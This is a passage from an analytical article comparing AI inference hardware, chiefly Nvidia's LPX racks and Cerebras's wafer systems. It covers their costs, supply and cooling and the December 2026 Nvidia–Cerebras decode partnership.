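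Google's TPUs, its AI processors, keep their weights in HBM, as Xie, Nanos and Kan explain, so memory bandwidth limits their per-user speed as it does for GPUs. They compete with LPX mainly for customers who want cheap tokens at moderate speeds, as do AMD's GPUs. AMD's closest answer to LPX is its July 2026 agreement to combine its Helios GPU racks with Cerebras's wafers, which Shilov reported in *AMD and Cerebras partner on low-latency, high-throughput AI inference* (2026).

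LPX's toughest competitor may be Nvidia's own GPUs. In August, Xie, Shan and Chu expected Blackwell GPUs to reach at most 200 tokens per second per user on frontier models, and about 100 in practice. OpenAI now runs GPT-6 Astra's Ultrafast mode on Blackwell GPUs at up to eight times its Standard speed. If Standard is about 40 tokens per second, Ultrafast exceeds 300. SemiAnalysis has examined TileRT, software that makes GPU clusters generate tokens faster for fewer users. Such software can bring GPUs closer to the limit set by their HBM but not past it, so SRAM machines should remain the fastest, although customers who find 300 tokens per second fast enough will not need them.

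### What Nvidia offers besides speed

A company that buys LPX can also get the GPU racks for prefill and the Dynamo software from Nvidia. Most large AI companies already own Nvidia GPUs and employ engineers who know CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming them. CUDA helps less with LPX itself, because the LPU uses a separate compiler. But a customer's existing GPU software can still handle prefill, and perhaps attention, so only part of the system is new.

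Nvidia also has an advantage in supply. Samsung makes the LPU on its SF4 process, which Patel and colleagues say has more spare capacity than TSMC's N3, the advanced process that limits production of most leading AI chips. The LPU also needs no HBM, which is scarce. Nvidia can therefore make more LPUs without making fewer GPUs. Patel and colleagues describe this as extra capacity that no other company can get.

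Cerebras has part of the same advantage. Its wafers need no HBM, and TSMC makes them on an older 5-nanometre process. Xie, Nanos and Kan estimate that a CS-3 and its memory server contain about $450,000 of parts, of which the wafer accounts for some $20,000. Much of the rest goes on custom equipment to deliver 25 kilowatts to the wafer and cool it.

Cooling also makes the CS-3 harder to install. The system needs about 4 litres of water per minute for each kilowatt, nearly three times as much as Nvidia's reference design for GPU racks. The water has to reach the wafer at about 21 degrees Celsius, whereas Nvidia's GPU racks can use water at 45, so Cerebras's site in Oklahoma has a large chiller plant. Xie, Nanos and Kan expect the CS-4 to need about as much water per kilowatt as Nvidia's racks, which would let customers use standard equipment.

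### The costs and risks of buying LPX

The most obvious drawback of LPX is the number of racks it needs. A 2-trillion-parameter model needs 16 LPX racks at 8 bits per parameter, in addition to the GPU racks that handle prefill. Operators must also decide in advance how many of each kind of machine to buy. Xie, Shan and Chu warn that the right ratio changes over the five or more years that such equipment lasts. For example, reasoning models increased the amount of decoding, and agents that reuse cached input then reduced the amount of prefill. Operators can reassign GPUs from one phase to the other, but LPX and Cerebras's wafers are too specialised for that, so both carry the risk of buying the wrong ratio.

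A risk specific to LPX is that Nvidia had no part in designing its chip, the LP30 LPU, according to Patel and colleagues. Groq never turned the preceding generation into a product, because the links between its chips could not reach the advertised speed. The LP30 appears to have fixed this fault, and the Gemma test shows that a rack works. Nvidia also hired most of the people who know the design. Downing's *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal* (2026) reports that several former engineers have since sued Groq's board, alleging that it kept billions of dollars from other shareholders. The complaint concerns how the board divided the money, so it poses no obvious threat to the supply of LPX.

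The planned successors may be a better reason to wait. According to Patel and colleagues, the LP35 will be a modest revision on the same Samsung process, but it will add NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit number format. This could cut the number of racks needed for a 2-trillion-parameter model from 16 to 8.

The LP40 is a much larger change. Nvidia plans to design it together with Feynman, a future GPU generation, and connect it through NVLink, the fast network that joins Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia also plans to bond a layer of DRAM, a denser kind of memory, directly to the chip, which would ease the LPU's memory shortage with only a small loss of speed. But TSMC would make the LP40 on a version of its N3 process, so Nvidia would lose the supply advantage that makes the current chip attractive. These plans date from March 2026 and may have changed.

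Customers may be just as tempted to wait for Cerebras's next machine. Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, told Reuters that he expected speed to increase fourfold and throughput 20-fold by the end of 2027. The company also intends the CS-4's rack to take later processors, which could spare customers from replacing the power equipment. Like Nvidia, Cerebras has a commercial interest in promoting its plans.

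### The partnership of 1 December

Nvidia and Cerebras announced a multiyear partnership on 1 December 2026, at Nvidia's GTC conference in Washington, D.C. The first joint system combines Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, the GPU rack generation before Vera Rubin, with Cerebras's CS-3. The GPUs handle prefill, the CS-3s handle decode, and Dynamo coordinates them. Nvidia says the system serves "the premium range of the inference market".

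When a request arrives, Dynamo looks for GPUs that already hold part of its KV cache and schedules the rest of the prefill there. A Cerebras program called KVPortal then sends the cache over Ethernet directly into the memory of the CS-3 system, which generates the reply. If the agent calls a tool, the result goes back to the GPUs for prefill. By then the context also includes the tokens the CS-3 has just generated, so the GPUs must obtain or recompute the cache entries for those tokens.

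Long contexts make the transfer harder. At a CS-3 wafer's full network speed, the 8-gigabyte cache used in earlier examples would take 53 milliseconds to arrive. In that time, a CS-3 running gpt-oss-120b could generate about 160 tokens at the speed Cerebras claims. If the model runs across several wafers, each needs only the part of the cache for its own layers, and the parts can travel at the same time. GeekRadar's *NVIDIA and Cerebras split an AI answer between two machines* (2026) warns that a congested link or busy decode machines could use up much of the time saved by splitting the work.

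Cerebras says the first installations in customers' data centres have begun, and it expects to offer the combined system in its own cloud before the end of the year. The companies plan to add Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 and Cerebras's CS-4 and CS-5 in 2027. They are also exploring a connection through NVLink Fusion, which opens Nvidia's fast network to other companies' chips.

Neither company disclosed the financial terms. *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (Voltgrid News, 2026) notes that they also gave no speed, power figure or customer name. They promise greater throughput per megawatt, which depends heavily on the number of GPUs each wafer needs, because a GB300 rack is rated at about 135 kilowatts, nearly as much as five CS-3 systems.

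### Why Cerebras wanted GPUs

A wafer is inefficient for prefill, which depends more on arithmetic than on memory. Cerebras advertises 125 quadrillion operations per second for the CS-3's wafer, but this assumes that the chip can skip most calculations because they involve zeros. Without that assumption, Xie, Nanos and Kan put the figure at 15.6 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second. One Rubin GPU performs 17.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second. Even if each 16-bit operation counts as two 8-bit ones, the wafer does only about as much arithmetic as two Rubin GPUs, and it draws 25 kilowatts.

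On 14 November, two weeks before the Nvidia announcement, Cerebras moved prefill for its public gpt-oss-120b service from CS-3s to AMD GPUs. Talpade reports that this raised throughput per megawatt fivefold without slowing generation. If the CS-3s decoded no more efficiently than before, prefill must have been taking up at least four-fifths of their capacity.

The gain might be smaller for coding agents, because they reuse most of their input from the cache and so have less prefill to move. The figure also comes from a few hours on one service, and Nvidia has published no equivalent for the GB300.

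Cerebras therefore had a strong reason to add GPUs, but AMD was already supplying them and Amazon was ready to supply Trainium. Nvidia could offer access to the many data centres that already have its racks. Tom O'Malley, an analyst at Barclays, said the deal would give Cerebras access to more potential customers, according to Inquisitr's *Cerebras shares jump more than 19% on multiyear AI inference deal* (2026).

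Cerebras could use more buyers. Two related customers in Abu Dhabi, the technology company G42 and a university, provided about 86 percent of its revenue in 2025. The day before the announcement, its shares closed about 46 percent below their price when it went public in May. But it already had $25.4 billion of contracted work to deliver, so getting more output from each wafer may have mattered as much as finding more buyers.

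### What the partnership means for LPX

In August, Cerebras would work with everyone in AI hardware except Nvidia, as The Next Web put it. Its plans then would have brought prefill orders to AMD and Amazon, but Nvidia can now compete for them. Nvidia sells both halves of the system if LPX becomes the preferred machine for decode, and it can still sell the GPUs if Cerebras's machine does. 박 (2026), in *엔비디아, 'AI칩 경쟁사' 세레브라스와도 동맹* for the Korean news site iNews24, likewise interpreted the deal as a way for Nvidia to strengthen its position in inference by working with a competitor.

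This is the best-supported explanation of Nvidia's side of the deal, because it doesn't assume anything is wrong with LPX. But the deal makes LPX easier to replace, and Nvidia appears to have decided that selling more GPUs is worth that. Customers could previously see LPX as the only very fast decode machine that came with Nvidia's GPUs and software. From 2027, if the plans hold, they could put a CS-5 beside the same Vera Rubin racks and still use Dynamo.

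A less flattering explanation is that LPX alone cannot meet the demand. The evidence for this is circumstantial. More than three months after Nvidia announced full production, there was no known public LPX service, whereas Cerebras was already serving customers. LPX also has no measured result on a very large model. However, Nvidia has not said how many racks it can build or has sold, so a shortage is only a guess. The joint system also starts with GB300 racks, which LPX was not designed to extend, so for now the system may mostly reach customers who have these older GPUs and would not have bought LPX anyway.

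The companies' statements do little to settle the matter. Sean Lie, Cerebras's chief technology officer, said everyone benefits when developers can use both kinds of hardware in one system. Ian Buck, who in March had presented the LPU as the Rubin GPU's coprocessor, said the work with Cerebras provides "long-context, extremely low-latency inference". Neither mentioned LPX, though Buck's description would fit it equally well. The next day, Nvidia published its proposal to use LPX in quantum error correction, so it has not abandoned the product.

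The connection through NVLink Fusion could matter more than the first joint system. The LPX connects to Nvidia's GPUs over Ethernet and will not get NVLink until the LP40. If the exploratory work with Cerebras succeeds before then, Cerebras's wafer could have a faster link to Nvidia's GPUs than the LPX does.
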